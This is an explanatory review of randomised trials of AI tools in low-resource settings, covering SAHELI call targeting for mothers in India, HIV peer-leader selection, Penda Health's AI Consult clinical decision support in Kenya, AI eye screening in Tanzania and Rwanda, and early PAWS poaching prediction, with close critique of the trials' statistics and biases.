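Rotation was also easy to beat. In the first week, all of the algorithm's calls went to women who had stopped listening, compared with 64% of the calls in rotation. A simple rule of phoning only women who hadn't listened the week before could have done the same, but no group in the trial tested it. Of the disengaged women phoned in the first week, 31.2% of those the algorithm picked were listening by week seven, compared with 13.7% of those phoned in rotation. However, some women start listening again without a call, and the algorithm may have picked more of them.

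The 622 prevented drops mean that about 1.2 percentage points more women across the whole group were listening in an average week. Each call added about 0.4 weeks of listening, which is a small gain for a conversation with a health worker but several times what calls in rotation seem to have achieved.

### A new training method

Based on this trial's results, ARMMAN began using SAHELI in April 2022. Verma and colleagues say in their overview of the project that it benefited more than 350,000 mothers. This figure measures reach, since SAHELI picks only a minority of women for calls. Nobody has measured how many of the 350,000 listened more because of SAHELI.

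The next trial compared two-stage learning, which trains the model to make accurate predictions, with decision-focused learning, which trains it to make good choices of whom to call. In *Case Study*, Verma, Mate and colleagues followed 9,000 women who had registered between April and June 2022, again in three equal groups. One group got no live calls. In each of the others, staff phoned 300 women a week for six weeks, and the researchers then observed for four more weeks.

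| Group of 3,000 women | Engagement drops prevented, out of 1,765 | Reduction | p-value against no calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls chosen by decision-focused learning | 560 | 31% | 0.024 |
| Calls chosen by two-stage learning | 181 | 10% | 0.48 |

The trial found no detectable difference between two-stage learning and making no calls, a disappointing result because the approach had cut drops by 32% the year before. The new version used a neural network instead of 40 clusters, but it was still trained to predict first and rank afterwards. The margin of error includes the earlier 32%, so the results don't contradict each other. Staff also phoned 60% of each group, three times the earlier share, so many calls went to women well down the list.

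Decision-focused learning clearly did better than no calls, but its advantage over two-stage learning is less certain because the researchers report no direct test of the difference in drops. Working back from the two published p-values gives a p-value of roughly 0.13 for that comparison. ARMMAN nevertheless describes the study as "proving its practical effectiveness", and in the overview Verma and colleagues conclude that, in general, good decisions matter more than accurate predictions. They may well be right, given a later analysis in which the researchers used the women's behaviour during the trial to reconstruct whom the system should ideally have called. Decision-focused learning had put 41% of these women at the top of its list, compared with 22% for two-stage learning, even though its predictions were worse for the group as a whole.

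The study directly compared the two methods on how much women's listening changed from the two weeks before a call to the two weeks after. Women picked by decision-focused learning listened to about 17 seconds more of each message, and those picked by two-stage learning listened to about 7 seconds more, a significant difference. But the two methods picked different women, and a method that tends to pick women whose listening has temporarily dropped will seem to produce big improvements, because many of them would have recovered anyway.

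This trial had no rotation group. Verma and colleagues reasoned that two-stage learning had already beaten simpler rules, so a new method only had to beat two-stage learning. That reasoning relies heavily on the earlier result, which had a p-value of 0.098. Neither trial compared decision-focused learning, the version ARMMAN went on to use, with calls made in rotation or at random.

### Finding the women who would have been called

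Standard statistical tests assume that one woman's result doesn't depend on another's. Both trials violated this assumption, as their authors acknowledged, because calls were rationed and a woman could go without one simply because someone else in her group ranked higher. The usual formulas for p-values are therefore not guaranteed to be accurate.

Trials of this kind are also noisy. They compare the averages of whole groups, including the women who got no call, so if one group happens to have a few more keen listeners, they can hide the effect of the calls. *Improved Policy Evaluation for Randomized Trials of Algorithmic Resource Allocation* (2023) proposes identifying people who would have been treated the same way in either group and averaging over the ways chance could have swapped them between groups. In simulations based on the records of tuberculosis patients in Mumbai, the ordinary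 analysis would have needed between 2 and 13 separate trials to match this method's precision.

Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024), who include members of the SAHELI team, used a simpler method in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Index-Based Treatment Allocation*. They ran the algorithm on the group that received no calls, identified the women it would have chosen, and compared them with the women staff had phoned. This excludes the women the algorithm would not have chosen, who add only noise. In their simulations, the method usually cut the margin of error by more than half.

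The researchers applied the method to the trial of 9,000 women. Over the original ten weeks, they still could not show that the average call chosen by two-stage learning had any benefit. For decision-focused learning, the lower end of the 95% range was around zero. The results were clearer for women whom staff phoned early, when the algorithm was choosing from the top of its list. Women picked by decision-focused learning in the first week, or the first few weeks, listened significantly more than their counterparts. After adjusting for the women's backgrounds, the researchers found the same for those picked by two-stage learning in the first weeks. When they followed the women for 25 weeks instead of ten, they could establish effects up to 50% larger in some cases, so the benefit of a call seems to last.

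This is better evidence than the original analysis that the calls helped the women at the top of the list. It also suggests that phoning 60% of a group was a poor way to test an algorithm designed for when calls are scarce. Boehmer and colleagues explain that the trial used so many calls because the original analysis could hardly detect the effect of a few. However, they still compare the chosen women with women who got no call. This shows that the chosen women benefited, but other women might have benefited just as much.

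### A first survey of mothers

Until then, the researchers had measured only listening. Earlier studies of mMitra had linked regular listening to better knowledge and infant care, so the team expected AI-chosen calls to lead to healthier behaviour. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (Dasgupta, Hedge and colleagues, 2024) was the first attempt to test this, with 60,464 women.

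There is strong evidence that the calls increased listening (p < 0.0001), but only by an average of 7.4 seconds per message over the next twelve messages, or about a minute and a half in total. A health worker could have conveyed as much extra information during the call.

Health workers then tried to survey 6,448 mothers who had little schooling, a low income or no phone of their own. About half answered, and their answers to 20 questions were scored. For the main comparison, the researchers selected treated women whose listening had risen relative to everyone else's and paired each with a woman from the control group who had been similar beforehand, which left 218 pairs. The treated women scored higher on average, but the p-value for the combined score was 0.13.

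The selection biased the comparison in favour of the calls. The researchers chose treated women whose listening had increased, while the listening of their matched controls could have risen or fallen. A woman may listen more because she has got her own phone or become more worried about the baby, and either could also improve her answers. Across all the matched pairs, without this selection, the differences were much smaller.

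One of the 20 questions, on how a baby responds when its mother smiles or talks to it, had a p-value of 0.002, low enough to remain significant after correcting for the number of questions. In the team's next study, the score on a similar question was 0.697 without calls and 0.724 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.41).

### The behaviour study

The team attributed the inconclusive result to small numbers and noisy answers, and redesigned the study. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 34,453 registered women. That total is a poor guide to the precision of the health results, because most of the women dropped out of the analysis at various stages.

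| Stage | Group with AI-chosen calls | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Registered | 34,453 in both groups together | |
| Still active | 19,970 in both groups together | |
| Chosen by the algorithm | 4,495 | 4,495 (on paper only) |
| Answered the live call | 3,469 | No call made |
| Gave birth after the call date | 1,496 | 1,901 |
| Answered the survey | 701 | 850 |

The 1,551 women surveyed are 4.5% of those who registered. Most of the losses are harmless. It makes sense to leave out inactive phone numbers and women whom the algorithm would not have chosen, and a question about life after birth is no use if the birth came before the call. (The text also mentions about 12,000 live calls, which can't be right. Each woman could have only one, and the group had only about 10,000 active women.)

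The study grouped women into three cohorts by the month they registered, and the main results come from two of them. The researchers matched each treated woman to a control with almost the same Whittle index, the score used to decide who gets a call. The published margins of error imply that the treated and control groups each had between 450 and 500 women remaining.

Interviewers phoned the women about three months after their due dates, without knowing which of them had received an earlier call. Each answer got a score between 0 and 1. On a yes-or-no question, the average score is the share of women who gave the desired answer.

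| Survey question | Control | AI-chosen calls | p-value | p-value corrected for 22 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was the baby's weight at birth? | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 | 0.18 |
| Still taking calcium after delivery? | 0.244 | 0.306 | 0.041 | 0.91 |
| Taking iron after delivery? | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.098 | 1 |
| Did you know the baby's birth weight? | 0.991 | 0.993 | 1 | 1 |
| Which pill prevents anaemia? | 0.457 | 0.431 | 0.47 | 1 |
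| Which pill strengthens bones? | 0.494 | 0.497 | 0.98 | 1 |

Dasgupta and colleagues highlight the first three rows as statistically significant improvements. They report a 28% increase for calcium, although the scores in their table give 25%. The absolute increase is 6.2 percentage points, or about one extra woman in sixteen. Iron rose by 4.9 points, but its p-value of 0.098 is above the usual threshold for significance.

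The paper tabulates 22 questions, three of which have p-values below 0.1. About two would be expected to fall below 0.1 by chance even if the calls had no effect. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest way to allow for this, multiplies each p-value by the number of questions and leaves none close to significant. Bonferroni is harsh, particularly when the questions are related, but a more lenient method that limits the share of false discoveries still gives adjusted p-values of 0.18 for birth weight, 0.45 for calcium and 0.56 for iron. The correction would have been unnecessary if the team had named calcium in advance as the main outcome. They registered the trial, but the paper doesn't name a main outcome.

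A real effect on supplements is still possible. Treated women were no better at naming the pills and reported taking no more iron or calcium during pregnancy, but intake during pregnancy had less room to improve. About 83% of each group said they had taken the recommended amount while pregnant, whereas only about a quarter of the control group were taking either supplement after delivery. The researchers point out that health workers often fail to advise women about supplements after the birth, so a phone programme may help most in that period.

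The study scored a birth weight of 2.5 kilograms or more as a correct answer and a lower weight as wrong, so a mother who knew that her baby weighed 2.2 kilograms would have lost the point. The paper interprets the higher score as better knowledge, but 99% of women in both groups told interviewers that they knew the weight. The question seems to measure how heavy the babies were. If so, low birth weight fell from about 23% to 16%, which would matter far more than a gain in knowledge. That would be a surprisingly large effect for one phone call late in pregnancy, and it could easily be due to chance or to differences between the women surveyed.

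### Who answered the phone

In the treated group, the researchers surveyed only women who had answered the live call, which excluded 1,026 of the 4,495 the algorithm had chosen. They could not do the same in the control group, because nobody had phoned those women. A woman who answers an unexpected call is more likely to have a working phone to herself and some interest in the programme, and she may also find it easier to get calcium tablets.

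Dasgupta and colleagues left out women who didn't answer their calls, because an unanswered call can't help and including those women would dilute the effect. They argue that matching on the Whittle index makes the groups comparable, since the index already reflects a woman's background and listening. But two women with the same index can still differ in how likely they are to answer a live call. In the 2020 pilot, which had the same problem, 43.6% of the women whom callers reached went on to listen regularly, compared with 37.6% of all the women they tried to reach. Nishtala and colleagues reported both figures and warned that whatever made a call succeed might also affect how much a woman listened.

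Selection could explain a good part of the calcium difference, but is unlikely to explain all of it. About 23% of the chosen women didn't answer. Suppose the same share of the surveyed control group would not have answered, and that such women are half as likely as the others to take calcium. The control women who would have answered would then score about 0.276, compared with 0.244 for the whole surveyed control group, and the gap would shrink from 6 points to 3. The true bias is probably smaller, because everyone in the survey had at least answered the survey call. The team could have avoided the problem by surveying everyone the algorithm chose in both groups, then dividing the difference by the share of treated women who answered.

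The third cohort showed no significant difference between the groups. The researchers attribute this to its women already listening more, even without calls, so extra listening taught them little. They add that important advice recurs in several messages, so regular listeners have more than one chance to hear it. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the result, and the cohort could also have served as a check on the other two. If the explanation is right, the calls improve health behaviour only where listening is poor.

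The study also had no group of women phoned at random or in rotation. Dasgupta and colleagues considered such a group unnecessary because the earlier trials had shown that the algorithm chooses well. But those trials measured listening, and the one comparison with a simple rule was inconclusive. The women whose listening improves most may not be those whose health improves most. Jain and colleagues found that a large share of the women being called had at most one of ARMMAN's three risk factors (little schooling, low income and no phone of their own), and judged that a call did very little for them.

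The study also cannot separate the effect of listening from the effect of the call. A woman who has spoken to a health worker may take calcium because of something she was told, and may be more inclined to give the approved answer when ARMMAN calls again. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that AI-based calls lead to better health behaviour by increasing engagement. Their data give reason to suspect that live calls help some women keep taking calcium after birth. A new trial could test this by phoning a randomly chosen group and making calcium use its one main outcome.

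### Peer leaders for HIV prevention

Another trial, in a large American city, did compare an algorithm with an established way of choosing peer leaders, which is to pick the most popular people. As in the HEALER pilot, the peer leaders were homeless young people trained to encourage condom use and HIV testing. Popular people often know one another, so their advice may keep reaching the same group.

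The researchers had to choose leaders without knowing most of the friendships or how readily advice would spread. In their system, CHANGE, social workers interview about a fifth of the young people to find out who they spend time with. Half of those interviewed are picked at random, and each of the others is a random friend of someone already interviewed. Because popular people appear on more friends' lists, this finds well-connected people with few interviews. The algorithm then looks for a set of leaders who would do reasonably well whether advice spreads easily or hardly at all. It also allows for half of those invited not turning up, and chooses again after each round of training.

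Rice, Petering and colleagues (2016) described an early pilot in *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders*. They followed 62 homeless young people after an algorithm chose 11 peer leaders. The share who had been tested for HIV in the past six months rose from 58% to 76% after three months, but condom use hardly changed. The pilot had no comparison group, and only 38 people were left at the end.

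*Clinical trial of an AI-augmented intervention for HIV prevention* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2020) enrolled 713 young people at three drop-in centres. Each centre hosted three groups, at least six months apart. One group had leaders chosen by CHANGE, one had leaders chosen by popularity, and one had no leaders. Leaders trained for half a day, then had three months to spread the message, with regular support. The researchers interviewed everyone about their friends to make the popularity method as strong as possible.

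The results are given as odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds were lower than in the group without leaders.

| Reported behaviour in the past month | CHANGE: odds ratio (95% range) | Popularity: odds ratio (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Anal sex without a condom | 0.69 (0.49–0.98) | 0.80 (0.55–1.17) |
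| Vaginal sex without a condom | 0.78 (0.57–1.04) | 0.88 (0.62–1.23) |

Wilder and colleagues conclude that CHANGE was substantially more effective than choosing by popularity, because only CHANGE produced a significant improvement over having no leaders. This argument is no stronger than the similar one Mate and colleagues made about calls in rotation. The paper reports no direct test between the two methods, and their ranges overlap so much that a test would very probably have found no significant difference. The improvement did come sooner with CHANGE, mostly within a month, while the popularity groups took three months, which could matter at centres where most clients leave within six.

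The results also call for caution because each method had only three groups, so one unusual group could shift its result. The researchers had to assign whole groups to a method instead of individuals because friends talk to each other, and they call the design quasi-experimental. A third of the participants missed the one-month survey and 42% missed the three-month survey, although those who dropped out had reported similar sexual behaviour at the start. The outcomes are also self-reported. Wilder and colleagues expect any dishonesty to affect all the groups equally, but people who had heard about condoms from friends for weeks may have felt more pressure to say they used them. This would make both methods look better than having no leaders, without necessarily favouring one method over the other.

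Even if the two methods worked equally well, CHANGE would be more practical because it requires interviews with a fifth of the young people instead of all of them. Mapping friendships can take social workers a week or more. Wilder and colleagues also mention theoretical work suggesting that programmes may sometimes do better by recruiting slightly more leaders at random, without mapping friendships. None of the nine groups had leaders chosen that way, so the trial doesn't show whether a drop-in centre with a small budget should pay for the interviews or train a few more young people.

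## Trials of AI that assists clinicians where doctors are scarce

ARMMAN's algorithm helps decide who gets a health worker's time, but it doesn't affect the care patients get at a clinic, where there may be no doctor. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, less than a tenth of the average for rich countries, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). AI could give staff with less training a second opinion, or read an eye scan that would otherwise wait weeks for someone at a hospital. Researchers judge such tools by their accuracy, their effect on clinicians' decisions or their effect on patients' health, and it is easy to mistake success on one measure for success on another.

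Accuracy is how often the AI is right about questions or images collected beforehand. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) gathered 5,609 clinical questions from community health workers in Rwanda and compared five language models' answers with those of local clinicians. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, which covers a similar comparison in Kenya, reports that experts in the Rwandan study rated the models 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than the clinicians on a five-point scale. In *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (2026), the International Centre for Eye Health in London (ICEH) describes a similar test in which researchers ran four commercial systems on the same Tanzanian eye photographs.

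In a randomised trial at LUMS, a university in Pakistan, 58 licensed physicians used either GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, or ordinary online resources. All had taken 20 hours of training in how to use AI and spot its mistakes. Those with GPT-4o scored 71% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 43% for the others. This is a very large difference, but the trial did not measure whether patients were better off.

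Better decisions may not improve health if most patients would have recovered anyway. Researchers have to follow patients after they leave the clinic to find out whether their health improved.

### A second check during the visit

Penda Health runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. Its tool, AI Consult, checks their work during the visit. Whenever an officer finishes part of the electronic record, such as the patient's history, the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o with instructions based on Kenyan guidelines. The officer then sees a green tick for no concerns, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, or a red pop-up for serious ones. Officers must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they can overrule it.

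One clinical officer told Michigan Public (2026) that she was listening to an infant through a stethoscope when she heard a whoosh, a sign of a possible heart defect. A specialist confirmed the defect. The officer credited AI Consult with helping her find it and said she would have missed it "on any other day".

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied the tool's introduction at 15 of the clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each clinic. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 57 officers with the tool and 49 without. A panel of 108 doctors, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The main results cover visits from March onwards, to give officers a month to get used to it. The error rates below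 are calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI Consult | Visits with an error, with AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the history | 28% | 19% | 32% (22–41%) |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1–19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7–24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7–18%) |

Even with the tool, the doctors found a significant treatment error in about half of the visits. When two of them rated the same record, they agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance. Random disagreement tends to hide a real effect, so it can't explain these reductions.

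A more important limitation is that the doctors judged records rather than patients. AI Consult encouraged officers to write more, and by the end of the study their typical note was about 600 characters long, compared with 490 for officers without it. An officer who had always asked about allergies, but only began writing down the answers because of the tool, would seem to have improved. This may account for some of the large improvement in history-taking. It is less likely to explain why the doctors also found fewer wrong medicines, so officers probably did make better decisions, but it is uncertain how much better. Korom and colleagues also had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, rate the records, and its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors. They acknowledge that a language model may favour notes that officers had revised to satisfy a language model.

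OpenAI funded the study, selected the doctors, and took part in the analysis and reporting.

Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit, and about 39% answered. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients seen with AI Consult said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.23). The study was too small to detect a difference of that size. Whether patients seek care elsewhere afterwards can also be a misleading sign of how good their care was. Those given an inappropriate medicine were less likely to seek care outside Penda than other patients (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

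### Fitting the tool to the work

Penda's first version of AI Consult, introduced in 2024, gave advice only when an officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored advice that was correct and practical. The second version therefore ran automatically, and the team had to decide when it should interrupt. They tried checking the record when the officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Checking after each part of the record gave officers time to change their minds.

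Other problems appeared only in the clinics. The software slowed down when many officers used it at once, so engineers rewrote it to respond in under three seconds on average. Some officers were used to writing their notes after the visit, when the patient might already have collected the medicines. Penda coached them to write them during the visit.

Even so, officers mostly disregarded the red alerts at first. Penda measured the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, including among officers without the tool, for whom it ran silently in the background. The share was initially 35–40% in both groups, so showing officers the alerts had made hardly any difference. Managers then coached officers individually, appointed enthusiastic colleagues as advisers and told officers how they ranked against their peers. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about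 40% among the rest.

Korom and colleagues credit this effort with much of the tool's effect. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool (95% range: 3% higher to 11% lower). The reduction later grew to 13%. A rough calculation from the two ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07 for the change, so part of it could be chance, and the faster software may also have helped. But the tool is unlikely to have prevented many errors while officers were ignoring it.

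Visits also took longer with AI Consult. The median was 16.4 minutes, compared to 13.0 without it, and the extra time was concentrated in visits where the tool ran many checks. Where patients are queuing, visits that are a quarter longer could mean that some people aren't seen.

### Whether patients got better

Agweyu and colleagues began a trial of AI Consult on 22 April 2025, four days after Korom's study ended. It is the only trial described here whose main target was patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

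The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Six Kenyan family doctors, who did not know which group each patient was in, decided which cases counted as failures.

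Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) seen with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) seen without it. But after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% range from 45% lower to 8% higher (p = 0.13).

Adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups of officers had their patients spread differently across the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, officers with the tool saw 1,088 trial patients and officers without it saw 401. At Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Comparing totals is unfair if failures are more common at some clinics than others, so the researchers were right to adjust. But the favourable estimate depends on a statistical model, which is one more reason to treat it cautiously.

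In absolute terms, the estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest. That is fair in absolute terms, but five fewer failures would be a reduction of roughly a quarter, and the language model cost only four US cents per patient. The trial had too few patients to detect such an effect reliably because its designers planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. They say that failures were rarer than expected, but the rate without the tool was exactly the 2% they had assumed.

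Several features of the trial may also have made the tool look less useful than it is:

- The trial excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or immediate referral, some of whom might have gained the most from a timely alert.
- Many officers in the control group had probably just spent 11 weeks with AI Consult in Korom's study, and may have kept the habits they learned.
- Penda already audited its officers' work and gave them feedback, so they may have had less room to improve than officers elsewhere.
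- Two weeks is too short for some errors to matter. The infant with the heart defect might not have counted as a failure even if the officer had missed it.

Another possibility is that the tool improves records and plans without doing much for patients. A panel of doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate more often when officers had the tool. The odds ratios were 1.74 for diagnosis (95% range 1.28–2.36) and 1.71 for treatment (1.25–2.34). But the researchers found no clear difference in specific decisions, including whether officers gave feverish patients the right antibiotics, started treatment for high blood pressure, or diagnosed malnutrition in children. Some of these checks covered only a few hundred patients, so the researchers could easily have missed an improvement.

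Patients seen with AI Consult spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, a saving larger than the cost of running the model. The researchers chose to analyze this spending only after the trial, and the comparison leaves out what Penda spent on software and staff. Visits lasted a median of 11 minutes in both groups, so the extra time in Korom's study may be avoidable.

### Ignored alerts and unsafe advice

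The trial's panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases. The researchers added no incentives to use the tool because they wanted to test it under ordinary conditions.

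These figures suggest that officers ignored good advice more often than they followed bad advice, but 42 unsafe alerts are too few to show how often officers accept mistaken advice. A green tick could also give false reassurance. In Korom's study, doctors found treatment errors in 34% of the visits where AI Consult's last rating of the treatment was green. The colours were still informative, since the error rate was 68% where the last rating was red.

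Agweyu and colleagues warn that clinicians who rely on AI for long periods may lose skills. Korom and colleagues found signs of the opposite. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits whose first alert was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that they had begun to avoid mistakes before the software flagged them. But they may also have learned what to write to avoid a red alert. Testing them without the tool would be a better measure of their skills.

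Staff filed 12 safety reports during Korom's study, seven about patients seen with the tool and five about patients seen without it. Two of the patients died. One, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, was seen by an officer who had the tool. The tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and a check of the baby's breathing, but alerts did not appear reliably on screen at that stage, and nobody knows whether the officer saw them. The other, a young adult with chest pain, was seen by an officer who did not have the tool. It was still running in the background and flagged the danger, but nobody could see the alert. Reviewers judged that both deaths might have been prevented if the officers had seen the alerts and acted on them.

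Penda found no case where AI Consult's advice had created a new risk. In three cases the tool failed to offer a safer alternative, including one where a woman in early pregnancy was given a medicine that was unsafe for her. In the later trial, 27 patients were hospitalized and six died, but independent reviewers linked none of these events to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe but say the trial was too small to rule out rare serious harms.

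### Eye screening and the wait for a result

Diabetes can damage the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, and early treatment is known to preserve sight. ICEH's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* explains that in Tanzania, a health worker photographs the patient's eyes at a screening session and someone at a hospital examines the pictures later. By the time patients hear that they need treatment, many have lost touch with the service. AI can read the photographs during the session.

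The International Centre for Eye Health (ICEH) and two Tanzanian hospitals tested AI-supported screening for diabetic retinopathy in a randomised trial of 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, funded by three charities. Half of the patients got an AI result immediately, then face-to-face counselling. The other half got their result and counselling by phone, typically two to four weeks later, according to the trial's protocol, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania* (Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues, 2024). Among patients whose disease was serious enough for referral, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the other group.

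ICEH's summary gives no margin of error for this 18-percentage-point difference. If about a quarter of the participants had disease that needed referral, the 95% range would be roughly 11 to 25 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The timing may have put the standard group at a disadvantage, though. If the eight weeks ran from the day of screening, its patients had only four to six weeks to attend after hearing their result, and some may have attended after the eight weeks ended.

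The trial tested two changes at once, since patients in the AI group got both a faster result and a conversation in person. A smaller trial in Rwanda came closer to isolating the effect of speed. AI read everyone's photographs, and the researchers randomly assigned 275 people who needed referral to hear the result immediately or after a human had checked the photographs three to five days later. In the immediate group, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of the others (p = 0.048). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost zero to about 24 percentage points. The eye charity Orbis describes the trial as its own and also owns the AI tool.

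Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026), in *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, combined the Rwandan trial with five other studies that appeared before the Tanzanian results. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend a referral appointment after AI screening (95% range 1.18–3.03). The researchers rate the certainty of this evidence as low, partly because the studies' results differed so much, and attribute much of the benefit to changes in how clinics referred and counselled people.

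Some of the comparisons also exaggerate what AI adds. In one American trial, 16 of the 25 young people whom AI screening had flagged attended an eye appointment, compared with 18 of 83 who were told to have a routine check without being screened. People who have just learned they may have an eye disease have a much better reason to go. Leigh and colleagues say that about one extra patient attended for every four screened, but they counted only people who were referred. The number who have to be screened for each extra patient who attends is several times higher, because most people with diabetes don't need a referral.

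AI is useful here because clinics in rural Tanzania don't have trained graders available for screening sessions, and ICEH says that local health workers can use the software quickly and easily. The AI doesn't need to read photographs better than a trained grader, who could also give an immediate result if present.

### Whether to wait for better evidence

OpenAI argues that language models have improved much faster than clinics have adopted them, and calls this the "model-implementation gap". On this view, delay leads to deaths, because patients keep receiving poor care while researchers run trials. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in poorer countries occur among people who had already reached the health system, so better care at existing clinics could save many lives. They also estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients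 to detect a modest reduction in hospital admissions and deaths. By the time the results were available, clinics could be using a different model.

None of these trials tested AI where the alternative is no care at all, which is where this argument is strongest. The tests of AI Consult compared clinical officers who used it with clinical officers who didn't, in urban clinics with laboratories, pharmacies and electronic records. Clinicians in a rural clinic may make more errors for the tool to catch, but the clinic may have no electronic records for the tool to read and no way to carry out the tests it recommends. Evidence from Penda therefore can't show what a chatbot would do for a village with no clinician.

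Clinics also have cheaper options than AI. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added simple reminders for common conditions to its records, alongside other efforts to improve quality. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year. This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the reminders from that of the other changes, and the reminders covered only some conditions. Still, a clinic with neither system should compare AI with simple reminders as well as with doing nothing.

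One argument for waiting is that the only trial to measure patients' health found no clear benefit, while coaching, software and longer visits take time and money. Waiting for regulators would not settle the question in Kenya, because the country's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

The case for adopting AI quickly is stronger for eye screening than for AI Consult, even though the Tanzanian trial didn't measure patients' sight. Treatment for diabetic retinopathy works, so getting more patients to a specialist should prevent some blindness, as long as the specialist can treat them. Delaying for years to count the people who go blind would be hard to justify. Tanzania's health ministry, a partner in the trial, has committed to using AI in diabetic eye screening in several regions. Almost two-thirds of the patients who needed a specialist still did not attend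 within eight weeks, so those regions will also need ways to get people to clinics and enough staff to treat them.

There is only weak evidence that the better-rated decisions made with AI Consult lead to better health, and more studies of error rates can't test whether they do. Clinics can study the tool while using it. Penda alone handles about 400,000 visits a year. If a few networks of that size introduced such a tool in stages, randomly choosing which officers or clinics got it first, they could study more than 100,000 patients while extending it to everyone. They would have to spend more on follow-up than Penda usually does. Only about 39% of patients answered its routine calls, whereas the trial's research assistants, who kept phoning until they got through, lost track of about 1%.

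## Field tests of poaching prediction and wildlife cameras

Park managers know about poaching mainly from what rangers happen to find. AI can help rangers find more, either by predicting where poachers will go or by recognising what unattended cameras photograph. Researchers have tested both, but they have mostly counted what rangers found or how many animals the AI identified correctly, which are proxies for the number of animals that survive.

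### Learning from patrol records

University researchers have been developing PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, since about 2014. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that rangers tested in Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. PAWS predicts where rangers will find signs of poaching such as cartridges, dead animals and above all snares, wire traps that poachers hide in the undergrowth.

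PAWS divides a park into cells of one square kilometre, and time into periods of two or three months. It learns to predict whether rangers will find poaching in each cell. Its inputs are facts about the cell that rarely change, such as slope, forest cover, animal density and distance to the nearest river, road, village and patrol post, and the distance that rangers patrolled there in the previous period, because a recent patrol may have scared poachers away.

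The patrol records come from SMART, a program that more than 800 protected areas use to log what rangers see. The rangers' GPS devices typically record a position only every 30 minutes, so the researchers had to reconstruct the routes in between and could not tell when rangers were searching carefully and when they were taking a break. Srepok's rangers ride motorbikes, so their recorded positions are farther apart and they can miss snares more easily.

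Rangers also rarely find poaching. Srepok's records contained 43,269 combinations of a cell and a period, and rangers had found poaching in 155 of them (0.36%). A model that always predicted no poaching would have been right more than 99% of the time but missed every case. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (Gurumurthy, Yu and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar problem in a Chinese reserve, where rangers found poaching in about 30 cells in an average year, found none in about 9,300 and never visited some 44,500. It fills part of the gap in the data with local experts' scores for the threat in different areas.

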